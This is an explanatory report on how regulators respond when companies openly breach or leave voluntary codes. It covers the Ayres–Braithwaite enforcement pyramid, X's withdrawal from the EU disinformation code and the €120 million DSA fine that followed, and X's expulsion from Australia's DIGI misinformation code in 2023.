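# How Regulators Respond When a Company Openly Breaks a Voluntary Code

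## What a voluntary code is and what can be done when it is broken

A voluntary code is a published set of commitments, not itself law, that a company may choose to sign. One example is the Advertising Code of Ethics that Australia's national advertisers run for their own industry. Governments like such codes because they tend to be cheaper and more flexible than legislation. Terry (2022), in *The Unusual Place of Industry Codes of Conduct in the Regulatory Framework*, cites a 1997 Australian government report that put the number of codes, standards and specifications in the country at upwards of 30,000, including mandatory ones. Terry complains that the word "code" indicates almost nothing about legal effect. It covers both vague ethical statements from trade associations and rules with the full force of law, so what anyone can do about a broken promise depends on the arrangements around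 the code.

A signatory is a company that has publicly accepted all or part of a code, as an Australian bank does when it adopts the Banking Code of Practice. The code administrator is the body, often an industry association, that runs the code and hears complaints under it. For instance, the Clean Energy Council runs a code for Australian retailers of solar panels. A statutory backstop is a law that a public authority can use against a company when the voluntary code fails, such as Australia's general ban on misleading conduct in trade.

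Co-regulation means that industry writes or runs the code while a public authority oversees it or can step in. The Australian banking code is an example because the banks' association wrote it and the financial regulator approved it. Terry would call that an "approved" code and keep "co-regulated" for codes that a regulator can enforce. The European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Interinstitutional Agreement on better law-making* (2003) uses a narrower definition, in which a legislative act sets the objectives and entrusts industry or other recognised parties with reaching them. It also requires lawmakers to decide in advance what happens if a party does not comply.

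The EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework combines most of these parts. American companies promise to handle Europeans' personal data to a set standard, and in return they may receive that data from the EU. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework Principles* make joining "entirely voluntary" and compliance compulsory for those who join. A company can join only if the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is the main American consumer-protection agency, or a similar body already has power over it. The International Trade Administration's *Self-Certifications under the Data Privacy Framework Program* (2026) counted 4,575 respondents.

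### Five different failures

People use "breaking the code" for at least five things, and an enforcer's options differ from one to the next.

A signatory may refuse to provide the regular data or statements that many codes ask for. Without them, outsiders can hardly tell whether the company is keeping its other promises. The refusal is easy to see, but it does not prove whether the company has broken those promises. The law can partly solve this problem. Under the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, courts and authorities can demand evidence for a company's factual claims and treat a claim as inaccurate if the company does not provide it.

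A company breaches a code in the ordinary sense when it fails to do what it promised, and the difficulty usually lies in how the promise is worded. The same directive treats a broken code commitment as misleading only if the commitment is firm, outsiders can verify it, and the company has told customers that the code binds it. The breach must also be likely to sway an average consumer's decision. A pledge to "strive for" something is probably not firm enough.

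An industry can also miss a collective target without any member breaking its own commitments. Suppose an association promises that its members' average emissions will fall to a given figure by a given year. No single company has promised to reach that figure, so a regulator has no obvious company to charge. Under the 2003 agreement between the EU institutions, lawmakers should plan for both non-compliance by particular parties and the failure of a voluntary agreement as a whole.

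False claims are the easiest of the five to punish. Under the EU directive, a company that falsely claims to have signed a code always commits an unfair practice, and nobody has to prove that the claim was likely to influence consumers. A case against a real signatory that falsely claims to comply requires more proof. In Australia, as Terry notes, such a claim may still be misleading conduct, for which the regulator or the injured party can sue.

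A company that leaves a code, or drops some of its commitments, ends its promise but does not in itself break it by doing so. Australian law makes this explicit for codes that the government has written into regulations but left optional. Such a code binds a company that has agreed to it until the company withdraws by the prescribed method.

A deception case needs a misleading statement, and a company that has openly announced its exit no longer claims to follow the code. An enforcer can then pursue only the company's conduct before the exit date, if there is evidence of it, and any badge or web page that the company forgot to take down. A signatory that expects an adverse finding therefore has a reason to leave first. Australia's competition regulator cited the "ongoing risk of withdrawal" when it argued in 2018 for making the country's grocery code mandatory. *Many Failures*, the World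 Privacy Forum's history of privacy self-regulation, argues that self-regulation cannot be meaningful if companies may drop out at will.

Drafters can discourage companies from leaving a code by making some obligations continue after membership ends. A company that withdraws from the Data Privacy Framework must keep applying the framework's principles to the data it received while it was a member and confirm every year that it is doing so. Otherwise it must protect the data by another authorised means, return it or delete it. A company that the U.S. Department of Commerce removes for persistent non-compliance must return or delete the data.

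### The possible responses, in rising order of severity

| Response | Who can take it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| No action | Anyone | Nothing |
| Public criticism | Ministers, regulators, campaigners, competitors, the code administrator | Evidence of the failure |
| Expulsion from the code | The code administrator | A contract or membership rules that the company accepted |
| Referral to a public authority | The code administrator, sometimes a government department | An authority with the power to take the case |
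| Action under deception law | A consumer or competition authority; in some countries also competitors and customers | A law against misleading statements, and a public promise that proved false |
| Enforcement of a statute for which the code served as evidence of compliance | The authority in charge of that statute | Powers under the statute to investigate and penalise |
| Replacement of the code by law | The legislature, or a minister with delegated powers | Legal authority to make the rule, and political support |

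When a regulator takes no action, it may have chosen not to act or may lack the power to, and the two look the same from outside. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) says it does not enforce compliance with industry-led voluntary codes. A regulator may also lack the resources to act. The World Privacy Forum points out that industry knows the FTC cannot police a scheme with hundreds or thousands of members.

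Public criticism requires few resources, and it may affect companies more than its lack of legal force suggests. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite discuss interviews with executives whose companies had gone through scandals. They report that serious damage to profits was not widespread, but that the executives cared deeply about the publicity and regarded their reputations as priceless. These companies wanted to be thought respectable, so their experience is weaker evidence about one that is content to be seen defying a code.

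A code administrator's power comes from contract. Terry describes two usual routes. The signatory either signs an agreement with a central body that can enforce the code, or writes the code into its contracts with customers, who can then enforce it. The last resort is expulsion. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Compliance and monitoring*, a guide for code drafters, also lists warnings, corrective advertising, fines and supplying a product free of charge when a company breaks a rule. Administrators may hesitate to use any of these sanctions against members whose fees fund them. Expulsion also has no effect on a company that wanted to leave anyway, unless membership was valuable. Membership is valuable to Australian solar retailers because they generally need to be signatories to get access to government financial incentives. Similarly, a company removed from the Data Privacy Framework list loses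 the right to receive European data under the scheme.

Referral passes a case from a body that can only expel the company to one that can order it to act. This does not itself punish the company, and its value depends on what the second body does with the case. The Data Privacy Framework tries to settle this in advance by having the FTC give priority to referrals from the Department of Commerce and from European authorities. Under EU consumer law, someone who complains to a code administrator can still go to court, though a member state may require them to try the administrator first.

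A voluntary promise can first become enforceable by statute through deception law. In the United States, this law rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts in commerce. The FTC (1983) described its approach to deception in a policy statement that remains a standard reference. In a later privacy report, the FTC (2012) said that it would take adherence to a strong privacy code into account in its enforcement work, and that companies could face action if they did not honour the codes they signed. The European Union's directive requires member states to give courts or authorities the power to stop a misleading practice without proof of loss, intention or negligence. States may also let them order a corrective statement. Ireland's *Consumer Protection Act 2007* applies the rule to any "firm commitment" in a code that a trader claims to follow, and British guidance,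 *Unfair commercial practices*, lists failure to comply with a code among misleading actions.

The European rules protect consumers making decisions about products, so they may not cover a promise that a company made to a minister but never mentioned to its customers, even if the company breaks it publicly.

Signing some codes gives a company a convenient way to show that it complies with a statute. Leaving or breaching such a code does not necessarily violate the statute, but the company must then show compliance another way. If it cannot, the authority can use its powers under the statute. Unlike a deception case, this option remains after the company withdraws from the code, because the statutory duty applies whether or not the company signed.

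Replacing the code with law is the most severe step, partly because the law applies to every company, including those that followed the code. In the EU, the Commission can propose legislation when an industry fails to observe its own code. The process is shorter in Australia. The Australian Treasury's *What are industry codes of conduct?* explains that the government can prescribe an industry code by regulation, which makes it unlawful for the companies covered to break it. The government can make the code mandatory for a whole industry or leave it optional and enforce it only against companies that opt in. The optional version has proved unpopular. In 2022, seven years after it was created, Terry could find only one example.

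### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known approach to choosing among these steps comes from Ayres and Braithwaite, who arrange a regulator's sanctions as a pyramid. The width of each layer shows how often the regulator uses that sanction. Their example has persuasion at the base, followed by a warning letter, civil penalties, criminal prosecution, suspension of a licence and, at the tip, its permanent loss. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up when the company does not respond, and moves back down when it does.

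A second pyramid, for whole industries, starts with self-regulation. The next level is "enforced self-regulation", in which firms write their own rules and the state approves them, then enforces them if the firms do not. Above that is command regulation, first with punishment at the regulator's discretion and then, one level up, with automatic punishment.

The central claim is that mild steps work because the regulator can escalate to harsher ones. Part of the argument draws on game theory, in which the political scientist John Scholz had modelled the regulator and the firm as players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating in any single round but both do better over time if both cooperate. Under his assumptions, a good strategy for the regulator is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating until the firm cheats, then punishing it, then forgiving it as soon as it complies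 again.

The rest of the argument comes from Braithwaite's fieldwork in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. Managers there often did costly things because they thought them right or because the law required them. A regulator who starts with punishment insults such people and provokes organised resistance, while one who never punishes invites everyone else to take advantage. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles's estimate, based on his experience of American price control in the Second World War, that 20 percent of firms will obey any rule, 5 percent will try to evade it, and the other 75 percent will obey as long as the threat to the 5 percent is credible.

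A single enormous sanction cannot replace intermediate penalties. If a regulator can punish a television station only by taking it off the air, it can punish almost no one, and broadcasters know this. Intermediate penalties also discourage stalling. A firm can gain by haggling over compliance as long as delay carries no penalty, so the penalty has to rise while the haggling continues.

The book offers limited evidence for its theory. A study of 96 Australian agencies identified a group of "benign big guns", which had very large powers but hardly ever used them. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than others. They also accept that persuasion will fail against a purely profit-seeking firm that meets the regulator only once. In a later web summary, Braithwaite emphasizes third parties more, arguing that without them the regulator will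 be captured and corrupted by money, and lists more recent studies that support the approach. Regulators have often found gradual escalation hard to carry out.

Voluntary codes make escalation harder because different bodies control the sanctions. An administrator can expel a company but cannot prosecute it, and a consumer authority can prosecute but cannot legislate. Each step up therefore requires another body to act, and a company may reasonably bet that it won't. Where there is no sanction between criticism and new legislation, the government is much like the broadcasting regulator whose only sanction was unusable, although economists who model the threat of legislation as a bargain find that the threat can sometimes be enough. Tit-for-tat also requires the regulator to know what the company did last, so a refusal to report is more damaging than it looks.

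## Twitter leaves the EU disinformation code, 2023 to 2026

In February 2023 Twitter, since renamed X, filed a largely empty report under the European Union's Code of Practice on Disinformation, and in May it left the code. In December 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law that sets binding duties for online platforms, on legal grounds other than its departure from the code.

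### The code and its reporting duty

The Commission started the code in 2018. According to *But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024), reviewers found the first version vague and complained that it lacked measurable objectives and an independent check on the platforms' claims. A stronger version followed in June 2022. Each company chooses which of its promises to sign. These include keeping advertising money away from people who spread disinformation, labelling political advertisements, acting against fake accounts, giving researchers access to data and working with fact-checkers.

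The 2022 code has 44 commitments, divided into 128 more specific measures. For most measures, signatories must answer questions in words or figures. Under commitment 27, for example, platforms promise to give vetted researchers access to data through an independent body. They agree to help set up and fund that body, share data through it and run pilot projects in the meantime. They must then disclose how much they paid and how many research projects received data.

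Major platforms report every six months and other signatories once a year, according to the European Commission. The reports are meant to show, for instance, how much advertising revenue a platform withheld from disinformation sites.

### A largely empty report, then the exit

Thirty signatories published their first reports on 9 February 2023, using a common template of about 150 questions. The European Commission's *Signatories of the Code of Practice on Disinformation deliver their first baseline* (2023) credited Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok with "strong commitment to the reporting" but said Twitter had provided "little specific information and no targeted data". The Commission's press release of the same day, *Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2023), added that Twitter had given no information on its promises to support fact-checkers. In the release, Věra Jourová, a vice-president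 of the Commission, said she was disappointed and expected "a more serious commitment" from the company.

Mündges, Park and their colleagues compared Twitter's report with those of the other four big platforms. They read all 859 pages and scored the answer to each measure as poor (1), adequate (2) or good (3). Two people coded each section independently, and the lead authors settled the differences. Twitter scored 1.0, with information missing on every measure. The other four averaged 2.0. Their written answers were incomplete for 49 percent of measures and their figures for 58 percent. Instagram answered a question about media literacy tools by describing a campaign that taught young people about privacy settings and screen time.

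The Commission's praise for the other four was therefore generous. The scores measure reporting, not conduct, so a platform could have done the work and described it badly. Mündges and Park doubt that this explains Twitter's report, which left many sections blank and included passages that seemed to be copied from the company's website. They conclude that Twitter had little intention of keeping to the code.

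Late on Friday 26 May 2023, Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for the internal market, announced on Twitter that the company was leaving the code. "But obligations remain," he wrote, and "You can run but you can't hide." He added that fighting disinformation would become a legal obligation under the DSA on 25 August. Twitter had not confirmed the decision when DW's report *EU* (2023) appeared the next day. The Irish Times' *Twitter withdraws from EU disinformation code, commissioner says* notes that Twitter had signed the 2022 code before Elon Musk bought the company. Under Musk, it had since lost its entire Brussels office.

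In the three and a half months between the February report and the withdrawal, the Commission responded only with public criticism. It had few other options because the code was self-regulatory and the DSA's duties did not yet apply to Twitter. The company left in May, before the next reports were due in July, and so also avoided a second public comparison with its competitors. Twitter chose to leave the EU code, whereas Australia's industry body expelled X from a similar code later that year.

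### How the DSA gives a voluntary code weight

Breton based his reply on a law that often mentions codes but never makes them compulsory. The text the Council of the EU (2022) adopted links codes to fines in several steps.

As a first step, Article 34 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year. These risks include negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security. Mündges and Park point out that the article does not mention disinformation by name, although its wording is broad enough to cover it.

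Article 35 then requires the company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has identified, with particular attention to fundamental rights. The company can choose among many listed measures, including changing its recommendation algorithm or terms of service and cooperating with other platforms through a code of conduct.

According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, Article 45 requires the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, where the national regulators sit, to encourage voluntary codes with clear objectives, performance indicators and regular reports. If companies systematically fail to comply with a code, the Commission and the Board "may invite" them to take the necessary action. The article provides no stronger sanction.

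Audits add some pressure and provide evidence of what a signatory did beyond its own report. Article 37 of the DSA requires each large platform to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, covering both its statutory duties and any commitments it has made under a DSA code. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and must add recommendations and a timetable if the opinion is anything short of "positive".

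Recital 104 contains the most direct link between a code and a breach of the law. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, which guide its interpretation but do not impose duties of their own. Under recital 104, joining a code and complying with it may count as an appropriate way to reduce a risk, but taking part does not create a presumption that the platform complies with the law. If a platform refuses the Commission's invitation to take part "without proper explanations", the Commission may consider the refusal when it decides whether the platform has broken the law. Under recital 103, public oversight should not impair the voluntary nature of codes.

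Fines are the last step. Under Article 73, the Commission can find a company in breach for violating the DSA itself, an interim order, or a commitment the Commission made binding during an investigation, but not for breaking a code. Non-compliance with a code may still attract penalties under the DSA, as Mündges and Park write, but only indirectly. The Commission would have to show that a platform no longer did enough about a real risk after dropping a measure. It could then fine the platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaching Article 35. The platform could reply that it was handling the risk in some other way.

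Much of this did not yet apply to the disinformation code when Twitter left. The code became a DSA code of conduct on 1 July 2025, 25 months later, and X did not join the new version. It is also unclear whether leaving the older, self-regulatory code would count as refusing an invitation under recital 104.

### From withdrawal to fine

| Date | Event | Months after withdrawal (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
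| 26 May 2023 | Breton announces Twitter's withdrawal | 0 |
| 25 August 2023 | DSA duties begin to apply to Twitter | 3 |
| 18 December 2023 | Commission opens formal proceedings | 7 |
| 5 December 2025 | Commission fines X €120 million | 30 |
| 16 February 2026 | X, a related company and Musk go to court | 33 |
| 15 July 2026 | Commission announces that it has accepted X's action plan | 38 |

The Commission opened its case less than four months after the DSA began to apply to the company, but then took almost two years to reach a decision. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) notes that this was the first finding of non-compliance since the law came into force, which may account for some of the delay.

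EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)* sets out the three parts of the fine. The largest, €45 million, was for the blue checkmark. The checkmark had signalled that an account was authentic, but X gave it to paying users without sufficiently checking who they were. The Commission found that this deceived people, exposed them to impersonation and other scams, and breached Article 25's ban on deceptive design.

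The Commission fined X another €40 million for obstructing researchers. Article 40(12) requires large platforms to give eligible researchers access to publicly available data. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) lists four failures the Commission found: X defined eligibility too narrowly, reviewed applications badly, restricted the amount of data and the length of access, and used its terms of service to forbid researchers from collecting data themselves.

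The remaining €35 million was for X's advertising repository, the searchable public archive of advertisements that Article 39 requires. eucrim, a European law journal, reports that the archive did not clearly show what the advertisements contained or who had paid for them, and that X had put up obstacles to using it.

X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court. heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* lists three separate cases, brought by X's operating companies, by X.AI Holdings and by Musk personally. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) summarises the eight arguments of X.AI Holdings. Several concern liability, including the company's denial that it is the "provider" of X and its objection to paying for a period before it existed. It also argues that the Commission read all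 three articles too broadly, withheld evidence and set the fine without considering that the alleged offence was new. If the court accepted the arguments about Articles 39 and 40(12), other platforms' duties would also become narrower.

X kept working with the Commission while suing it. X had 60 working days to explain how it would fix the checkmark and 90 to submit a wider plan on advertising and data, according to Digital Watch's *EU targets X for breaking the Digital Services Act*. Leibniz-HBI's *EU Proceedings Against X* cites media reports that X sent its checkmark proposals on time.

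The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) describes the wider plan, in which X promised a faster advertising archive with better search and more information. X would also screen researchers more quickly, give eligible ones free access to public data, and stop contractually banning them from scraping it. The company has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. The European Board for Digital Services had considered the plan insufficient overall, mainly because of its audit arrangements. The Commission accepted it after clarifying several points that X had to take into account.

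Bekavac and Palmieri think researchers may get access to X's data but find little of use in it. X promised "appropriate volumes of data" without defining "appropriate". When they tested Instagram's and TikTok's research tools, Instagram's minimum follower count alone excluded 49 percent of the posts their test accounts had seen. They also report that X changed auditors after receiving the only critical report in the first round of DSA risk audits, so the quality of the promised audit will depend partly on who carries it out.

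### How much of the code the fine covered

Two of the three grounds, which account for €75 million of the fine, deal with subjects that the code also covered. AlgorithmWatch's *Platforms' promises to researchers* (2023) lists transparency in political advertising and data access for researchers among the promises that platforms made in 2022. The code's promises on advertising transparency concern political advertisements, whereas the DSA requires an archive of all advertisements. The third ground, the checkmark, relates only loosely to the code, through the signatories' promises to act against fake accounts and other manipulation.

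Even where the subject is the same, X owed the duty under the DSA whether or not it stayed in the code. TikTok had stayed in, and the Commission still investigated its advertising transparency. TikTok settled by offering binding commitments, which eucrim reports the Commission accepted on the day it fined X.

The DSA also gave the Commission a way to bring X back towards the code, since an action plan under Article 75 can include a promise to join a relevant code of conduct. The Commission's description of X's plan mentions no such promise.

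The fine did not address fact-checking or the flow of advertising money to disinformation sites, two subjects that only the code covered in detail. It also did not settle whether X does enough about disinformation under Articles 34 and 35. According to Digital Watch, the Commission's broader investigation into information manipulation and illegal content on X continued after the fine, and a separate DSA inquiry concerns Grok, X's AI chatbot. Breton had said that fighting disinformation would be a legal obligation from August 2023, but more than three years later the Commission has not decided what that obligation requires of X.

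The European Commission has begun to apply the same articles to fraud. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, it accuses Meta of failing to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The finding is provisional, and Meta can still respond. The Commission reached it more than two and a half years after opening the case. Political disinformation is likely to be harder to address, because much political falsehood is lawful, while fraud is illegal and causes measurable financial losses.

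### Other platforms promise less

By early 2025 the remaining signatories were preparing to turn the code into a DSA code of conduct, which would make their commitments subject to audit. Each company had to restate which promises it accepted, and several accepted fewer than before. Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025) compares the old and new promises. Across all the services it examined, the total fell 31 percent, from 855 to 586, and the number about fact-checking fell 64 percent, from 73 to 26.

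| Service | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Advertising | 49 | 21 | −57% |
| Bing Search | 75 | 34 | −55% |
| LinkedIn | 99 | 48 | −52% |
| Google Advertising | 79 | 42 | −47% |
| Google Search | 70 | 55 | −21% |
| Instagram | 113 | 96 | −15% |
| Facebook | 112 | 96 | −14% |

Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice* quotes the companies' reasons from the documents, which the Commission published on 22 January 2025. Google dropped fact-checking for Search and YouTube, saying it was not an "appropriate, relevant and practicable" way for those services to reduce the risk. Microsoft's LinkedIn considered it disproportionate to its "risk profile". TikTok said it would keep its fact-checking promises if similar services did the same. Meta kept its own for now but warned that it might later replace fact-checkers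 with notes written by users, as X had done.

Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* calls the explanations vague and finds that LinkedIn's conflicts with the company's own risk assessment. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN, 2025) called the complete withdrawal of Google and LinkedIn from the fact-checking chapter "extremely concerning" and argued that research shows fact-checking labels are effective. The network represents fact-checkers, some of whom work under contract for the platforms, so it has both expertise and an interest in the outcome.

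The companies that shortened their lists did so before the stricter regime began, as one would expect when breaking a promise is about to have more serious consequences. This legal explanation fits the evidence better than a political one, although both pressures were present. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had just ended the company's fact-checking in the United States and aligned himself with the new administration there, yet Meta's services made some of the smallest cuts and Microsoft's made the largest. Google and LinkedIn also wrote about risk and proportionality, in the language of Article 35, as if preparing for an audit.

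The Commission went ahead with the conversion three weeks later. On 13 February, *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) announced that the Commission and the Board had approved the conversion, which would take effect on 1 July. The release still listed "fact-checking coverage across the EU" among the code's subjects and did not mention that Google and LinkedIn had dropped it. It encouraged signatories to fill the gaps in their data and complete a rapid response system for elections. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, promised to "engage with the signatories".

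In an Agence France-Presse report carried by Courthouse News, an unnamed EU official said that if Meta wanted to leave the code, "we cannot force them to stay". The official added that signing did not bring a "presumption of innocence", since platforms still had to take effective measures.

The Commission kept one source of leverage by offering, in its release, to recognise "full adherence" to the code as an appropriate safeguard. A company that has left out the fact-checking chapter can hardly claim full adherence, so it may have to justify its alternative if the Commission investigates. How much that matters depends on what Article 35 requires of a platform that does not use fact-checkers, which is also unanswered in X's case. Google and LinkedIn remain signatories. Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part of European Digital* names X as the only major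 platform outside the converted code.

Some fact-checking continued. In a September 2025 review, the EFCSN described Meta's programme as among the best in many respects and found that TikTok still had one but used it for moderation, not to inform users. LinkedIn relied on a single partner for all of Europe. According to the European Commission, the first reports under the new regime cover July to December 2025.

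### The free-speech objection

Critics of the EU's approach call it censorship. Zuckerberg used that word for EU rules in January 2025, and ADF International, a legal advocacy group that supports X's appeal, applies it to the whole DSA in *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026). On the day of the fine, Chan (2025) warned in *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* that it could revive tensions with Washington over free speech. The US House Judiciary Committee has since published the European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025) online, although the Commission had marked it as sensitive and restricted its distribution.

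This argument is weak when applied to the fine. The Commission fined X for a misleading badge, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to research, and none of these findings required X to remove a post. Access to data also lets researchers check what a platform suppresses.

The objection is stronger against the link between the code and the DSA. A government that cannot ban false but lawful statements might still get platforms to suppress them. It could ask for a voluntary promise, then count an unexplained refusal against the company in a case that could lead to very large fines. Recital 104 permits something close to this. A cautious company might sign and remove more posts than it otherwise would, and users whose posts were removed would have no government order to challenge.

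The Commission replies that the code is voluntary and that its measures fight disinformation "while fully upholding free speech". Agence France-Presse reports that the EU considers fact-checking effective but does not force companies to use it. The events of early 2025 support that reply, because the Commission approved the code with Google and LinkedIn in it even after both had abandoned fact-checking. In a future investigation, however, the Commission could treat a company's decision to abandon fact-checking as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

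X's appeal is unlikely to settle the point. The free-speech argument in X.AI Holdings' case concerns Article 25 and the blue checkmark, and the published summary of its pleas does not mention the disinformation code.

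## Australia's industry body expels X, 2023

On 27 November 2023, six months after Twitter left the EU's disinformation code, an independent committee expelled X, as Twitter was by then called, from the equivalent Australian code. Weeks before a national referendum, X had removed the tool that let Australians report political misinformation, and it then failed to answer a complaint about the removal. The committee had no stronger penalty, and no public authority had the power to take over the case.

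### How the code works

The Digital Industry Group Inc. (DIGI), a trade association for technology companies, published the *Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation* in 2021. According to the code, the government requested it after an ACCC inquiry into digital platforms. The code covers disinformation, which people spread on purpose, and misinformation, which they pass on innocently.

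Every signatory must take steps to reduce the harm from false content and publish information about those steps. Most other commitments, such as letting users report content, cutting off advertising money for disinformation and helping researchers, are optional. ACMA's *Digital platforms' efforts under voluntary arrangements to combat misinformation and disinformation* (2024) shows that Meta had accepted all eleven of the code's outcomes, while the software company Adobe had accepted only five. Signatories also write their own rules about what users may post.

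A service with more than a million monthly users in Australia has to report every year. Smaller services file one report and update it if something important changes. The public can complain to DIGI about a material breach, but not about a single post. DIGI passes eligible complaints to a sub-committee whose members are independent of DIGI and the signatories. This separation matters because DIGI depends on contributions from technology companies.

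The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the federal communications regulator, has overseen the code since December 2019, when the government gave it the task. It reads the companies' reports, asks them questions and advises the government. In June 2021 it asked for powers to demand information, enforce industry codes and set its own standards, but it had none of these powers when the complaint about X arrived. In a September 2024 letter, it told a Senate inquiry that there was "no regulatory backstop" to make platforms sign the code or keep their promises (ACMA, 2024).

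### The complaint

In October 2023 Australians voted on whether to write an Indigenous advisory body, the Voice to Parliament, into the constitution. X's published policy banned voter suppression, intimidation, and misleading information about how to take part in a vote. In 2021 X had launched a tool in Australia for reporting such posts, according to Information Age's *X kicked off misinformation code for serious breach*. A user could mark a post as misleading and choose "Politics" as the subject.

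On 26 September the advocacy group Reset Tech Australia noticed that the option had gone. In its *Open Letter to X*, the group complained that the remaining categories, such as hate speech and spam, did not fit electoral misinformation. It acknowledged that X might have made a badly timed error or ended a trial of the tool, and asked for a quick reply.

Reset Tech Australia first tried to contact X on 27 September and approached DIGI on 3 October, according to its *Statement on removal of X's signatory status*. DIGI recorded the complaint on 5 October and sent it to the sub-committee the next day. The sub-committee's account of what followed appears in *Confirmation that X Corp (formerly Twitter Inc) closed and left closed* (2023), a North Coast Voices blog post that reprints DIGI's statement.

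An X executive agreed to attend a video meeting on 13 November, then pulled out less than two hours beforehand, citing ill health. X promised to send documents the next day but never did. It also ignored a list of questions due by 21 November. Meanwhile, RMIT CrossCheck, which the sub-committee had asked to examine X's website, confirmed that the reporting option was missing.

The sub-committee found a serious breach and removed X as a signatory on 27 November, 53 days after DIGI recorded the complaint. Its terms of reference allow this if a breach is serious and the company will not cooperate or fix it, or if a correction is no longer possible. The terms give a long failure to provide a reporting mechanism as an example. The sub-committee refused to give X a chance to fix the breach, reasoning that it could no longer be repaired because the referendum was over.

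X had broken provision 5.11 of the code (under Outcome 1c). The provision requires signatories to let users report behaviour and content that violate the signatory's own policies. The sub-committee looked only at whether X provided a way to report, and did not rule that any post was false or that X should have taken anything down.

This made the case simple to prove, but it exposed a weakness in the code. As Crikey explained, X breached the code by having a policy against electoral misinformation but no way to report violations. If X had scrapped the policy too, it might not have breached 5.11. Reset would then have had to rely on the much vaguer compulsory promise to reduce harm.

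The sub-committee has had few chances to show how it treats a company that does cooperate. ACMA's 2024 report lists only one other complaint the sub-committee had considered, also from Reset, and calls the number low given public concern. That complaint accused Meta of misdescribing how its system for labelling false posts worked. The sub-committee dismissed it, as Reset Tech Australia's *Statement on our complaint against Meta* reports with some bitterness.

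### What expulsion changed

Brookes noted in *Musk shtick*, on the day of the decision, that expulsion was the strongest sanction available and that it ended X's duty to report. In a commentary for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2023), the researcher Michael Davis compared the decision to "expelling a student for truancy". UTS had helped DIGI draft the code, so the criticism did not come from an obvious opponent of the scheme. The reporting tool was still missing when the sub-committee ruled, and after the expulsion no one could use the code to demand that X restore it. By April 2024, no rules about misinformation or disinformation applied to X in Australia (UTS, 2024).

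ACMA said the decision reinforced the code's integrity but called the loss of signatory status "a blunt instrument", because the public also loses the company's annual reports. However, ACMA's review of the remaining signatories was critical of their reporting. Redbubble, an online marketplace, gave no Australian figures for nine of the outcomes it had accepted. Meta reported removing 180,000 items from Australian accounts in 2021, but later described the same number as global. No signatory had made discernible progress towards setting performance targets. X's reports would probably have given Australians some information, but not enough to judge whether the company was keeping its promises.

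In April 2024, a man killed six people at a shopping centre in Bondi Junction, Sydney, and another attacker targeted a church in the suburb of Wakeley. False claims about the Bondi killer's identity spread online, and some appeared to have started on X. ACMA asked the code's signatories and six large platforms outside the code what they had done about misinformation. X met with ACMA but had not provided the information by September.

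Eleven companies replied, though some left out information ACMA had requested about how well their systems worked. Discord, Reddit, Snap and Yahoo replied even though they had not signed the code, while Redbubble, a signatory, is not on ACMA's list of companies that replied. Signing the code was therefore a poor guide to whether a company would answer a regulator that could not compel it to. X, which had already ignored ACMA's questions about its expulsion, might have been just as unhelpful had it remained a signatory.

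Reset argued that X cooperates with regulators in proportion to their powers and penalties. X's dealings with eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, are a useful comparison because eSafety had a legal power to demand information from the company. In October 2023, the month Reset complained to DIGI, eSafety fined X more than A$600,000 for an inadequate answer to such a demand. X did not pay. eSafety then asked the Federal Court for a civil penalty, while X asked for a review of the regulator's decision.

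The court upheld the fine in May 2026, after X admitted breaking the law, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's X loses Australia child protection compliance lawsuit* (2026). eSafety obtained an admission and a penalty, which DIGI's sub-committee could not have done. But this took 31 months from the fine, compared with the sub-committee's 53 days, and the statute did not make X cooperate at the start. Reset's argument is right about the outcome but too optimistic about how quickly legal powers work.

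### X's membership of DIGI

Joining DIGI and signing its code are separate decisions. In 2025 Snap, Spotify and eBay were members but had not signed the code, while Adobe and Redbubble had signed it but were not on the member list. Expulsion from the code therefore did not prevent X from belonging to DIGI.

Information Age's *X suspended by Australian tech lobby over unpaid fees* (2025) traces X's membership through archived copies of DIGI's website and the association's statements. DIGI removed X from its member list in late 2023, shortly before the expulsion, and relisted it on 1 February 2024, about two months after the expulsion. In June 2025 DIGI suspended X's membership over an unpaid annual invoice, a dispute unrelated to misinformation. X told the magazine that it was "a paid-up member". DIGI then confirmed that it had received the money, but not that it would reinstate X.

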